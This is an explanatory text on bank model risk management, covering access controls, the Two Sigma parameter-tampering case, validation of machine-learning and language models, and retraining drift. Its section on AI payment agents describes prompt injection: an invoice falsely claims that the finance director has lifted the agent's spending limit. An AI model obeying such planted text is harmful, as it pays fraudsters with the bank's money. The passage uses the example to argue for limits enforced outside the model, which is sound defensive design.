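| Threshold | Could hide an overoptimistic model by refusing more applicants | Could type 60% instead of 6% and approve almost everyone | Allowed to propose | Could raise the threshold to keep approvals steady as applicants get riskier |
| Prompts | Allowed to propose | Could leave a test prompt in the live tool | Could tell the language model to omit older missed payments | Could restore an outdated prompt |
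| Production | Could swap the trees after approval | Allowed to install | Could switch back to a more lenient version | Could release a model trained on a damaged file overnight |

These rules are harder to follow in an emergency. If the live model fails at two in the morning, the engineer can restore the previous version without waking the approver, because someone has already approved that version. If a bank also lets the engineer write a new fix without waiting for approval, it should require the engineer to use an emergency account that expires after a few hours and alerts a manager as soon as anyone opens it.

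### Two Sigma

In January 2025, Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades on its models' forecasts, settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, over access to its models. Two Sigma is not a bank, so SR 11-7 did not apply to it. According to the SEC's order, modellers could write to a database that held the parameters of models already in use. Employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not deal with it until August 2023. In the meantime, one modeller altered more than a dozen models without authorisation.

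The changes reduced returns in some of the firm's funds and client accounts by about $165 million in total, which Two Sigma repaid, and increased returns in others by more than $400 million. A manager who watched only the combined returns would have seen a gain and had little reason to investigate. Without admitting or denying the findings, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also covered a breach of whistleblower protection rules.

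In September 2025 the SEC sued the modeller, Jian Wu, and federal prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu manipulated at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the complaint, he told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, but his changes made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

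A copied forecast does harm because the firm treats it as independent. Suppose one model predicts that a share will rise by 2%, and another, built separately, predicts a fall of 1%, so the average is a rise of 0.5%. If the second model instead copies the first without the firm's knowledge, the average becomes 2%, and a firm that sizes its trades in proportion to the forecast buys four times as much. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that it had not intended.

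*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, adds the timing and the motive. Wu allegedly waited until the firm had approved and released his models before he changed their parameters. He also allegedly tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. The firm paid him about $23 million for one year, and when it uncovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. These are allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when the office announced the charges.

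Removing modellers' write access to released parameters would have prevented changes made through that access. Most other controls would only have detected them. A nightly comparison of each live model's hash with that of its approved version would have found a change within a day, whereas the alleged scheme lasted 21 months. The same comparison could also prevent changes from taking effect if the live system refused to load parameters that did not match. A log would have identified the account responsible, if someone had read it. Checking the models' forecasts for similarity might have exposed the copying but would not have explained it.

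None of these controls addresses the misleading tests, because models tested in that way reached the approvers through the proper channel. To detect such tests, a firm needs a validator who repeats them on data the modeller did not choose. The alleged attempt at concealment suggests that a firm should also suspend a suspect's access and copy the logs before asking for an explanation.

### Independent people and independent permissions

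The independence of validators is easy to confuse with the independence of permissions. A validator is independent if nothing in their job or pay depends on whether the bank approves the model, while permissions are independent if no single account can both make a change and put it into use. An independent validator could have examined every Two Sigma model before its release without preventing any of the later changes. A junior analyst may have a separate account for approving changes and still approve whatever the head of the team submits.

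Supervisors have been flexible about who validates a model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC preferred to judge independence by actions and outcomes, and let developers and users do some validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically. The PRA's draft gave firms several ways to keep validation impartial, including separate reporting lines, separate incentives and an outside check of the test results. Under the Federal Reserve's current text, the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on the bank's organisational structure.

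The absence of misuse is limited evidence that access permissions are safe. If a developer has been able to alter the live model for three years and has never done so, the bank has learned something about that developer, but anyone who later takes over the account or steals its password will also be able to alter the model.

Independent permissions and independent judgement need separate treatment because a small team can arrange the first more easily than the second. Suppose a lender's developer, analyst and head of credit have to fill all the human roles in the matrix. The software that stores the code can block any change approved only by its author, so the developer and analyst have to approve each other's work. Independent judgement is harder to get because the analyst may not understand gradient boosting and works beside the developer. OSFI lets institutions use objective third parties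 as reviewers, and the lender could hire one for the loan model while the three employees check one another's work on smaller models.

The arrangement often fails because of who holds the administrator's account. In a small team, the developer may also administer the software, and can then switch off the rule, make a change and switch the rule back on. Someone outside the team should hold that account. The lender can also review the approvals. If the analyst has approved 60 changes, most within a minute, and rejected none, the second approval is probably a formality.

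When software retrains and installs the loan model automatically, no one with a bonus at stake is involved, but the conflict of interest moves to whoever wrote the tests that each new version must pass. A developer who wants fewer interruptions could raise the permitted error in the average prediction from 0.5 percentage points to 5, and versions with much larger errors would then pass.

The matrix bars the retraining job from production, but a bank can still automate the whole process by dividing it among three programs with separate accounts:

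1. The retraining job reads the approved data and code, fits the trees and saves them in a holding area.
2. A testing program scores loans that the retraining job cannot read. If the trees pass, it adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.
3. A deployment program checks the signature and installs the trees. If the signature is missing or wrong, the previous version stays in use.

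The developer must not hold the signing key or be able to change the tests on their own. If all three programs run under one account, anyone who controls the retraining job can sign and install any model. OSFI expects firms to have processes for "autonomous re-parametrization", in which a model resets its own parameters, but leaves the design of those processes to the firm.

### What controls over financial reporting already cover

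Banks already use many of these controls for their financial reporting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to assess their internal control over financial reporting, and auditors of the larger ones must give their own opinion on it. Much of that work concerns IT general controls, which govern access and changes to the systems that produce the figures.

The loan model falls within this work if its predictions are used in the accounts. Suppose the bank sets aside money for expected losses on $800 million of loans, and loses 60% of the balance when a borrower defaults. At an average predicted default rate of 4.0%, the allowance is $19.2 million. If someone changes the calibration so that the average falls to 3.5%, the allowance drops to $16.8 million, and the bank reports $2.4 million more profit before tax. In its draft, the PRA considered the management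 of such models relevant to an auditor's assessment of the risk of material misstatement.

An auditor tests change approval by sampling changes from the live system's log and looking for each change's request, test results and approval. The approval should predate the installation and come from someone other than the person who made the change. The auditor samples from the log because a sample of approved requests would miss any change that nobody requested.

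In a user access review, managers check a list of accounts every few months and remove rights that people no longer need. The review catches rights that accumulate unintentionally. For example, a developer who moves to the validation team in May might still be able to change the code in August, and would then hold two roles that the matrix keeps separate. The review works less well for automated jobs because they don't change teams or employers, so nothing prompts a manager to ask whether they still need their access.

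Someone can corrupt the model through its data even when all these controls work. Suppose an outside company collects repayments for the bank, and 1,200 of the 100,000 loans in the training data came through one broker. Of those 1,200 borrowers, 120 (10%) defaulted. The broker bribes an employee of the collection company to mark 90 of the defaults as repaid. The broker's default rate in the data falls to 2.5%, and the next version of the model treats the broker's customers as unusually safe.

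An access review would find nothing wrong, since the retraining job had permission to read the file and ran on schedule. The log would show an approved program using approved code. A check on the overall default rate would probably miss the fraud too, because the fraud lowers it only from 4.0% to 3.91%. The bank could catch it by matching a sample of repaid loans with money received in its own accounts. The Federal Reserve and OCC supported this kind of check in SR 11-7, which said they wanted banks to analyse the integrity of outside information regularly.

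A prompt can also escape control simply because of where it is stored. The instructions for the account summaries may be in a settings page of the bank's customer-service software, where a team manager can edit them as easily as an email template. The edit doesn't require a release of new code, so it never enters the change process, and the auditors have no reason to examine the software if it does not feed the financial statements. Banks have had the same trouble with spreadsheets. A bank can move the prompt into the system that stores its code, or copy the settings every night and compare them with the approved version.

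### Permissions for AI agents

An AI agent needs its own permissions because it takes actions as well as producing answers. The bank's payment agent has to read invoices, look up suppliers and create payments. It does not need to add a supplier, change a supplier's bank details, raise its own spending limit, or edit its prompt or logs. Many firms already stop a clerk from both changing bank details and sending payments, because someone who can do both could pay themselves. An agent with both rights could repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone noticed.

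The agent should also have its own account. If it uses an employee's login, it can do everything the employee is allowed to do, and the log records its actions as the employee's. An agent that writes code for the loan model should likewise have one. It belongs in the developer's row of the matrix, where it can propose changes but not install them.

The bank has to enforce an agent's payment limits outside the language model. The prompt may instruct the agent never to pay more than $10,000, but the agent also reads text from strangers, which could override that instruction. For example, an invoice might contain a false statement that the finance director has lifted the limit, a trick known as prompt injection. If the payment system rejects anything above $10,000, it will block the payment even if the agent attempts it. A fraudster could still send twelve invoices for $9,000 each, $108,000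 in all, so the system also needs a daily limit.

A bank might have a second AI agent approve the first one's payments. The agents would have separate user accounts, but if they run on the same language model and read the same invoice, one misleading sentence in it may cause both to make an error. The second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as a purchase order that the supplier cannot edit.

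Supervisors have given banks few specific rules about these permissions. SR 26-2 excludes agents, and Protiviti (2026) argues that agents pose risks beyond traditional model risk that neither SR 11-7 nor its replacement addresses. For example, even a perfectly accurate agent would need payment limits. The OCC's and OSFI's approaches to risk rating come closer to addressing these risks because both can reflect an agent's autonomy. OSFI also asks model owners to consider whether an autonomous model needs alternative controls.

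Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, doubt the value of having a person approve each of an agent's actions. They consider it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. An employee with 300 payments to review in a day will probably approve most of them without checking. But accountability alone does not stop a payment, so it helps if the manager who answers for the losses can also set the agent's limits, and the agent's developers cannot raise them.

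## Independent validation of machine-learning models

Access controls keep the approved version of a model in place whether or not the model is good, so validators have to judge whether the bank should approve it. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 keeps the three parts of validation from SR 11-7: a review of the design, now called conceptual soundness; outcomes analysis; and ongoing monitoring. Each takes more effort for the monthly loan model than for a scorecard, and the review of conceptual soundness changes the most.

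### Conceptual soundness

A validator can review the design of a three-input scorecard from a single page. The validator checks the signs of the weights, asks the developer why the debt ratio has such a large weight, and refits the formula on another year's loans to see whether the weights stay about the same.

The loan model has 300 inputs and 400 trees, so nobody can review it by reading it. The validator can still question the developers' choices, such as the definition of default, the loans they left out and the depth of each tree. To assess the trees themselves, the validator can use interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models, the substitutes for theory that SR 26-2 accepts.

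To benchmark the loan model, the validator might fit a 15-input scorecard to the same data and use each model to select the safest 16,000 of 20,000 more recent loans. Suppose 480 of the loans selected with the loan model default, against 520 of those selected with the scorecard. If the bank loses 60% of an $8,000 loan in each default, the loan model saves it $192,000, which the bank can weigh against the added difficulty of checking the model. The PRA told firms in October 2025 that simpler techniques may be more appropriate where machine learning improves performance only a little. The validator should also read the files of applicants whom the two models rate very differently, because a fault in either model is likely to show up there.

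Partial dependence plots and permutation importance are two common interpretability measures. A partial dependence plot shows how the model's average prediction changes with one input. To plot the debt ratio, for example, the software sets every borrower's ratio to 10%, averages the predictions, then repeats this at 20%, 30% and so on. Permutation importance is the accuracy the model loses when the software shuffles one input's values among the borrowers.

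The other two measures explain a single prediction. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) runs the model on many slightly altered copies of one application and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory, to calculate how much of the gap between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction to attribute to each input.

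### A Shapley value worked by hand

Suppose 200 of 1,000 borrowers have missed a payment and 200 are overdrawn, including 160 who have also missed a payment. A simple model receives both facts but ignores the overdraft. It predicts a 12% chance of default for anyone who has missed a payment and 2% for everyone else, so the average prediction is 4%. For a borrower who has missed a payment and is overdrawn, the prediction is 12%, so the Shapley values must add up to 8 percentage points, the difference from the average.

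The calculation reveals the borrower's inputs one at a time, measures how much the expected prediction changes at each step, and averages each input's changes over both possible orders. If the overdraft comes first, the expected prediction rises from 4% to 10% (0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2%), because 160 of the 200 overdrawn borrowers have also missed a payment.

| Order | Points for the missed payment | Points for the overdraft |
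|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 8 (from 4% to 12%) | 0 (stays at 12%) |
| Overdraft first | 2 (from 10% to 12%) | 6 (from 4% to 10%) |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

The overdraft gets 3 points even though the model doesn't use it. This version of the calculation is called conditional because it accounts for what one input reveals about the other. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar two-input example to argue that conditional values can mislead.

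The interventional version breaks the link between the inputs. It keeps this borrower's overdraft but draws the missed payment from all 1,000 borrowers, so revealing the overdraft leaves the expected prediction at 4%. The missed payment then gets all 8 points, which matches what the model does.

But interventional values depend on combinations of inputs that may not exist. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) gives the example of a driving licence held by someone under 16. For the loan model, the software might score a $20,000 loan with a monthly repayment of $50. No loan in the training data looks like that, so the trees' prediction for it is arbitrary but still affects the explanation.

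### What correlation does to the rankings

In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026) measured how much correlated inputs distort explainability methods. They work in the Bank of England's Model Review and Development Division, but they published the study on the Bank's staff blog, so it does not represent the Bank's policy.

The researchers generated two kinds of dataset, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent in one kind and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20, a pattern the researchers consider typical of credit-risk data. The outcome was always a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise, so they knew how important each input was.

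The researchers fitted a linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), a gradient-boosted model and a neural network to each dataset. They then ranked the inputs with SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance, and compared each ranking with the true one for the ten most important inputs. A score of 1 meant the same order and 0 meant no relation. They repeated the exercise 500 times.

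With independent inputs, the scores were close to 1. With correlated inputs, the median scores typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative scores, which means the order was partly reversed. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while inputs of little or no importance rose into it. A validator has only one dataset and cannot tell from the ranking alone whether that dataset has produced a misleading result.

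One reply is that the study compared the rankings with the formula that generated the data, whereas an explanation should describe the fitted model. If a model relies on a stand-in for the real cause, a correct explanation should rank the stand-in highly. A single run from the research, which the PRA showed to firms in October 2025, supports this. All four methods ranked an input that was 35th in true importance second or third for both tree-based models. Permutation importance is high only if shuffling an input makes the predictions worse, so both models were probably using this input. For the linear regression, which suits data from a linear formula, each method's top ten included at least eight of the true top ten.

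The PRA concluded more broadly from the research that these methods are likely to mislead firms about how a model behaves, as well as how important its inputs are. One run cannot settle whether that is right. But a validator deciding which inputs to trace to their source needs to know what the model uses, while a manager who wants to know why borrowers default needs the true causes, which a SHAP chart cannot be relied on to show.

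Defenders also argue that the problem is not specific to Shapley values. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), any method has to decide how to divide credit among correlated inputs. On this view, the validator should choose the version of Shapley values that fits the question. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) favours interventional values for a loan applicant who wants to know what would directly improve their chance of approval.

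In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) changed the calculation of Shapley values to allow for correlation between features, which made the values more accurate in their examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that they favour this approach for risk management because interventional values test the model on data that never occur.

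Cickovic and Serafino consider such variants impractical for routine use. The conditional version requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, and a causal version requires a diagram of which inputs affect which others. Both demand a lot of work and are fragile when there are many inputs, which is a serious objection to using them on a model with 300 inputs.

Both papers, however, suggest explaining predictions by groups of related inputs. In the worked example, the missed payment and the overdraft together get 8 points under either version, so the dispute over how to divide the points between them no longer affects the explanation. The validator can rely on the group's total, but can't see how much each input contributed.

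Cickovic and Serafino also suggest testing how predictions respond to "what if" changes. For example, the validator could add one missed payment to each of 10,000 applications, adjust the related inputs to match, and count how often the predicted risk falls. If it falls for 700 applicants, the developers need to explain why, regardless of the rankings.

### Outcomes analysis and monitoring

To test a scorecard against outcomes, a validator groups borrowers by predicted risk and counts the defaults in each group. If 5,000 borrowers have an average predicted risk of 2%, the bank should see about 100 defaults, though random variation means the count will usually fall anywhere between 80 and 120.

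The same test works for the loan model, but a model with hundreds of inputs can be right on average and badly wrong for a small group. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) gives a synthetic example. The developer's note describes the predictions as acceptable, but one segment has 45 defaults instead of the expected 20. Nobody would notice 25 extra defaults in a portfolio where 4,000 are expected, so the validator has to search many segments. Some will look bad by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, a search of 200 segments produces about ten false alarms, so the validator should retest the suspicious segments on other loans.

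Ideally, the validator would test the model on loans newer than those used to train it, but no newer loans with 12-month outcomes exist for the version the bank trains in December 2026. The validator can instead refit the model as the developers would have in December 2024 and test it on loans opened from then until October 2025. This shows whether the training method works, but it doesn't test the December 2026 version on later loans.

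The validator also reviews the plan for monitoring the model once it is in use. A scorecard's plan might cover three inputs and a quarterly count of defaults. The loan model needs a longer plan, with numerical limits and a named person who must act when the model breaches one.

### Using a model before validation

If a bank urgently needs to use a model before its validation is complete, SR 26-2 suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Suppose the credit bureau stops supplying a field that the bank's old scorecard needs, and the loan model is ready but not yet validated. The bank could limit the loan model to 500 loans a month of up to $5,000 each, which caps the new lending at $2.5 million a month. A loan officer could also check every application with a predicted risk close to the threshold.

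The guidance sets no deadline for completing the validation. The bank's policy should set one, or the lending business will have little reason to help the validators finish once the model is bringing in loans.

### Validating the account summaries

The language model that summarises borrowers' accounts is outside SR 26-2, but a bank can still organise its validation in much the same way. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a framework, written at Wells Fargo, which judges summaries on completeness, fluency and hallucination (misstating facts). A bank could divide the errors in account summaries into narrower types and set a limit for each type.

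| Error | Example | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The summary leaves out two missed payments | Below 1% of accounts with missed payments |
| Invention | It mentions a repayment plan that does not exist | Below 1% of all accounts |
| Wrong figure | It gives a debt of $10,400 as $1,040 | Below 1% of all accounts |
| Wrong person | It blames the borrower for a joint account holder's default | Below 1% of joint accounts |
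| Poor wording | It repeats a sentence | Below 10% of all accounts |

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average score can hide a rare but serious failure, which is why separate limits matter. A tool that writes well could score 98% overall while omitting a missed payment from one account in fifty.

The test set should contain randomly chosen real accounts and additional difficult ones, such as joint accounts and accounts with conflicting records. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also recommend rewording or misspelling the source text and checking that the meaning of the output stays the same. They want validators to compare a generative tool with simpler methods. Here, a short program could list every missed payment from the repayment ledger. If that list gives credit officers most of what they need, the bank may not need the language model,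 or it could show the list beside the summary.

About 300 independent cases without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The exact number n is the smallest for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

The validator needs 299 summaries without an error. If one summary contains an error, the required sample rises to 473, and if two do, it rises to 628. The bank has to choose the sample size before the grading starts, because a validator who keeps adding cases until the tool passes gives a bad tool several chances to pass.

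The sampled cases must also be ones in which the error could happen. If 10% of accounts have a missed payment, a random sample of 299 contains only about 30 accounts where the language model could omit one. Finding no omissions in those 30 shows only that the omission rate is below about 9.5%. To meet the limit in the table, the validator needs 299 accounts with missed payments.

Ten edited copies of one account do not count as ten independent cases. Ahmadi Achachlouei makes the same point about families of test cases, and calculates that the error rate could still be as high as about 22% after 12 independent families are tested without a failure.

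Two people should grade each summary against the account without seeing each other's marks, and a third should settle disagreements. High agreement between the graders can be misleading when errors are rare. Suppose each grader flags 20 of 1,000 summaries, but only five appear on both lists. They agree on 97% of the summaries but would agree on about 96% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.23. In the pilot that Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes for validation agents, a kappa below 0.60 would count as a failure.

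The validator can also test the graders by planting known errors. If the graders catch only 80% of these, the required number of clean summaries rises from 299 to 373.

Grading by hand is expensive, so banks may want a second language model to grade most of the summaries. Payzun and colleagues, who work at the consultancy Prometeia, warn that such graders may score long answers, polite answers or answers from their own model family too highly, and that several graders may agree because they miss the same errors. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend that people always check a sample to measure the automated grader's error rate. The sample should include summaries the grader passed, because any omissions it missed will be in those.

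### Language models as validators

Banks can also use language models for some of the validation. Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (*Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services*, 2025) described a team of AI agents they had built at Discover Financial Services. One agent checked a model's documentation, another replicated the model, and others reviewed its concept and tested its performance. The researchers tried the agents on public datasets for card fraud, card approval and credit risk, and a person assigned the tasks.

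The researchers checked the agents' output themselves and found it accurate. But they did not plant faults for the agents to find or compare the agents with human validators, so the experiment shows that agents can carry out the steps of a validation, but not that they would catch a bad model. The agents also ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are much weaker than the models of late 2026.

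Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, ran a better test of fault-finding, though on medical data. They trained eight models, including gradient-boosted ones, to predict how stroke patients would fare. They made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each: a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or an implausible jump in risk. The underestimates were so large that an equivalent flaw in the loan model would lower a predicted 4.0% chance of default to 1.5%.

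GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It had no information about which ones had flaws and could only submit inputs and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and nearly always listed it first. All three failures were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. An audit typically took 16 minutes.

The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of these described real but small irregularities, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Even without a planted flaw in the model, 21 of 24 audits reported at least one problem. A validator would need a program to check each report before spending time on it.

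An ordinary script that the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The comparison favours the script because it was designed for these flaws, but the prompt also told GPT-6 Astra which kinds of problem to report. The study doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find kinds of flaw that the prompt doesn't name, which is where a bank would gain most from using it.

Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes measuring the gain more strictly, by crediting an agent only for faults that the bank's automated tests do not already report. In his synthetic scorecard exercise, a simple program that repeated the existing test results appeared to find three of the five faults, although it found nothing new. He has not yet tested a real agent this way.

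Reading documents is another promising use. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) gave several language models a published machine-learning paper on gesture recognition. Each identified the same leak between the training and test data. This was a single case, but an auditor that sees only predictions would have trouble diagnosing such a fault in the development method.

### The dispute over inner workings

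The Bank of England discussed AI with banks and insurers at three roundtables in late 2025. According to its summary, published in February 2026, several participants argued that the traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread. They considered the emphasis on understanding how inputs map to outputs untenable, or not fully effective, for increasingly complex models. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails, which are limits on what a system can do.

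These firms have an interest in lighter review, since the summary also lists cautious risk departments as a possible cause of delay in deploying AI. But part of their complaint is sound. Nobody can explain a language model's summary of an account by reading the model's parameters, and Cickovic and Serafino's results are a warning against relying on rankings of inputs.

The complaint is weaker for models like the loan model, because mapping their inputs to outputs is becoming easier. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model it audited. For the gradient-boosted models, the formulas reproduced about 98% of the variation in the predictions. The formulas were long, with a median of 128 terms across all the models, but a validator can test them term by term.

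Outcome tests also miss rare cases. If the loan model makes errors on a type of applicant who makes up one in 2,000, a sample of 299 has only a 14% chance of including at least one. Tests on past loans cannot show how the model will behave in conditions that did not occur during those loans. But decision trees cannot distinguish values beyond the range of their training data, so a validator can predict before any recession that a model built from them while unemployment never rose above 5% will treat 10% the same as 5%.

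Testers can simulate new conditions, but they need to understand the model and its data to do so well. When Okpala and colleagues replaced the numerical inputs of a credit model with random values, its accuracy fell from 93.4% to 79.1%. Some decline was inevitable because random values destroy information, and the result is a poor guide to how the model would perform in a recession, when incomes, debts and missed payments would change together. To design a realistic test, testers need to work out how these inputs would change and which of them the model relies on.

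The two sides may also mean different things by conceptual review. The roundtable participants objected to tracing how inputs become outputs. SR 26-2 describes conceptual soundness more broadly, including the main modelling choices, assumptions and data selection. OSFI likewise makes reviewers responsible for assessing a model's conceptual soundness, inputs and assumptions as well as its performance. After Canadian firms asked for more guidance on explainability, OSFI added it throughout the model lifecycle in its final guideline.

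A validator can do this broader review even for a language model whose parameters are secret. For example, if the ledger search stops at 50 transactions, the validator can see from the design that summaries of busy accounts will be incomplete. Testing the model only on quiet accounts would not reveal this problem.

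## When a retrained model counts as a changed model

A bank that retrains its loan model every month has to decide whether the validators' approval of one version carries over to the next. If approval always carries over, the bank could end up making loans using a model that no independent reviewer has examined.

### Kinds of change

| Kind of change | What happens | Example with the loan model |
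|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The bank adjusts some parameters or the output scale but keeps the structure | Adding 0.2 to every applicant's log-odds without touching the trees |
| Retraining | The bank fits the same kind of model again on newer data | Fitting 400 new trees to a 24-month window of loans that has moved forward by a month |
| Redevelopment | The bank builds a replacement with new inputs, a new method or a new target | Predicting default within 24 months instead of 12 |
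| Continuous learning | The model adjusts its own parameters as new outcomes arrive | Updating the predictions each time a loan reaches 12 months |

Supervisors use these words differently. EU rules use "recalibration" for much of what the table calls retraining. The PRA refers to "dynamic" models, which change autonomously in response to new inputs. The term covers both continuous learning and scheduled retraining that runs automatically.

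Running the same training code on new data is retraining, but how much the model changes depends on its type. Refitting the three-input scorecard produces three new weights and a new constant, which a validator can compare with the old ones in a minute. Refitting the loan model produces 400 new trees, which may split on different inputs and at different values. For a model like this, unchanged code is weak evidence that the model has stayed much the same.

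A change of data supplier is harder to classify. Suppose the bank switches to a credit bureau that counts a payment as missed after 15 days instead of 30. Many applicants will get higher predictions, even if the bank doesn't change the model's trees. Redevelopment is the closest description, because the model now has a new input under an old name. A Canadian bank doesn't have to decide which label applies, because OSFI expects a review either way.

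Moving the decision threshold fits none of the four kinds of change, because the predictions stay the same. It can still matter more than retraining. Moving the threshold from 6% to 5%, for example, led the bank to refuse 600 people. A policy on model changes therefore has to cover how the bank uses the predictions as well as how it produces them.

A card-fraud model might learn from every transaction. If the bank processes 200,000 payments a day, the model could have 200,000 versions a day, and comparing any two neighbouring versions would show almost no difference. The bank can instead save a copy each night and compare the copies. For approval, the model then counts as one that the bank retrains daily.

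### How small changes escape approval

The problem with frequent retraining can be set out as an argument:

1. A material change to a model needs testing and approval before the bank uses it.
2. Each retraining is a separate change.
3. The bank judges each change against the version immediately before it.
4. No single retraining is material.
5. Therefore, the model can become a very different one without anyone approving it.

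The conclusion follows from the four premises, so a supervisor who wants to avoid it has to reject at least one of them.

Suppose each monthly retraining raises the loan model's average predicted default rate by 1.5% of its value. The bank's policy is to send a new version to the validators if its average differs from the previous version's by 5% or more. The bank scores the same 10,000 past applications with every version so that changes in who applies don't affect the comparison.

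| Retraining | Average prediction | Change from previous version | Change from last validated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validated version | 4.00% | – | – |
| 1 | 4.06% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.12% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 4.18% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 4.25% | 1.5% | 6.1% |
| 8 | 4.51% | 1.5% | 12.6% |
| 12 | 4.78% | 1.5% | 19.6% |

The trigger never fires, yet after twelve rounds the average has risen from 4.0% to about 4.8%. On $800 million of loans, with a 60% loss on each default, the bank's allowance for expected losses rises from $19.2 million to about $23.0 million. The bank also refuses more applicants, because more of them now reach the 6% threshold.

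If the bank instead compares each version with the last validated one, the trigger fires at the first round n for which 1.015ⁿ is at least 1.05:

n ≥ ln(1.05) ÷ ln(1.015) = 3.3

The trigger first fires at the fourth round of retraining. If the validators approve the fourth version, it becomes the new baseline, and the trigger fires again at the eighth and twelfth rounds. The validators then do three reviews a year, instead of twelve or none.

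Small changes can add up even when they go in different directions. If a coin toss decided each month whether the average rose or fell by 1.5%, the twelfth version's average would have a 39% chance of differing from the validated version's by more than 5%. Small prompt edits to the account summaries can add up in the same way.

A trigger of this kind can detect that a model has changed, but not whether the change is an error. If actual defaults also rise to 4.8%, the retraining kept the model accurate, and the January version would have underestimated the bank's losses. If defaults stay at 4.0%, the retraining made the model less accurate. The bank has to investigate without knowing which will happen, because the outcomes take a year to arrive.

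### When the average stays still

A bank that tracks only the average prediction can miss a large change even if it uses the right baseline. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants rent their homes, and the validated version gives each of them a 5% chance of default. Over twelve retrainings, the prediction for renters rises to 7%, while predictions for the other applicants fall slightly, which keeps the average about the same.

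| Applicants | Number | Predicted defaults, validated version | Predicted defaults, twelfth retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 2,000 | 100 (5.0%) | 140 (7.0%) |
| Others | 8,000 | 300 (3.75%) | 260 (3.25%) |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4.0%) | 400 (4.0%) |

The average prediction is 4.0% before and after, so no trigger on the average would fire. But the bank lent to every renter under the validated version and now refuses all 2,000, which at $8,000 each is $16 million of lending. Each monthly step raised the predictions for renters by only about 2.8% of their value, so a separate trigger for renters would not have fired either if the bank had compared each version with the previous one.

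To catch this, the bank can count the applicants whose decision changes in either direction between the validated version and the new one. Some decisions will change by chance, because retraining on the same data with a different random seed also moves applicants across the threshold. The bank can measure this variation with a few such runs and set its limit on changed decisions above it.

### The PRA's rule on accumulated change

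In its draft principles of June 2022, the PRA proposed that whenever a model recalibrates automatically, its performance tests should also rerun automatically. It separately proposed testing material changes, including by comparing the old and new outputs with actual outcomes. Under this draft, a bank could not have skipped the performance tests on a self-recalibrating model just because the change was small.

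Some firms objected to how much computing the rule would require, according to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), its response to the consultation. They doubted that the rule was practical for every type of model, citing algorithmic trading and other pricing models. A pricing model that recalibrates every minute of an eight-hour trading day would need 480 rounds of tests a day. The objection is weak for the loan model, which would need twelve rounds a year.

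The PRA nevertheless dropped the requirement for all models and merged the two clauses. It said it expects firms to manage the risk of small recalibrations adding up to an untested material change, and that the draft clause on model changes already covered this. The draft clause had not mentioned accumulation, but in the final version, in SS1/23, the PRA asks firms to test material changes, "including material changes over a period of time in dynamic models". A British bank in scope therefore cannot defend the drifting loan model by showing that each month's change was small.

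The merged rule requires less testing than the draft. Under the draft, the bank would have had new performance results for every version. Now it needs them only once it decides that the accumulated change is material, and the PRA leaves the criteria for materiality to each firm's policy. The PRA also doesn't specify a baseline or the length of the "period of time". A bank that added up its changes separately for each quarter would find a 4.6% rise each time and never reach its 5% trigger.

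The definition of a dynamic model also has a gap. It covers a loan model retrained by a scheduled job, because that model changes autonomously, but it may not cover the same model if a developer starts the job by hand each month. The drift is the same in both cases, so a bank has no good reason to treat them differently.

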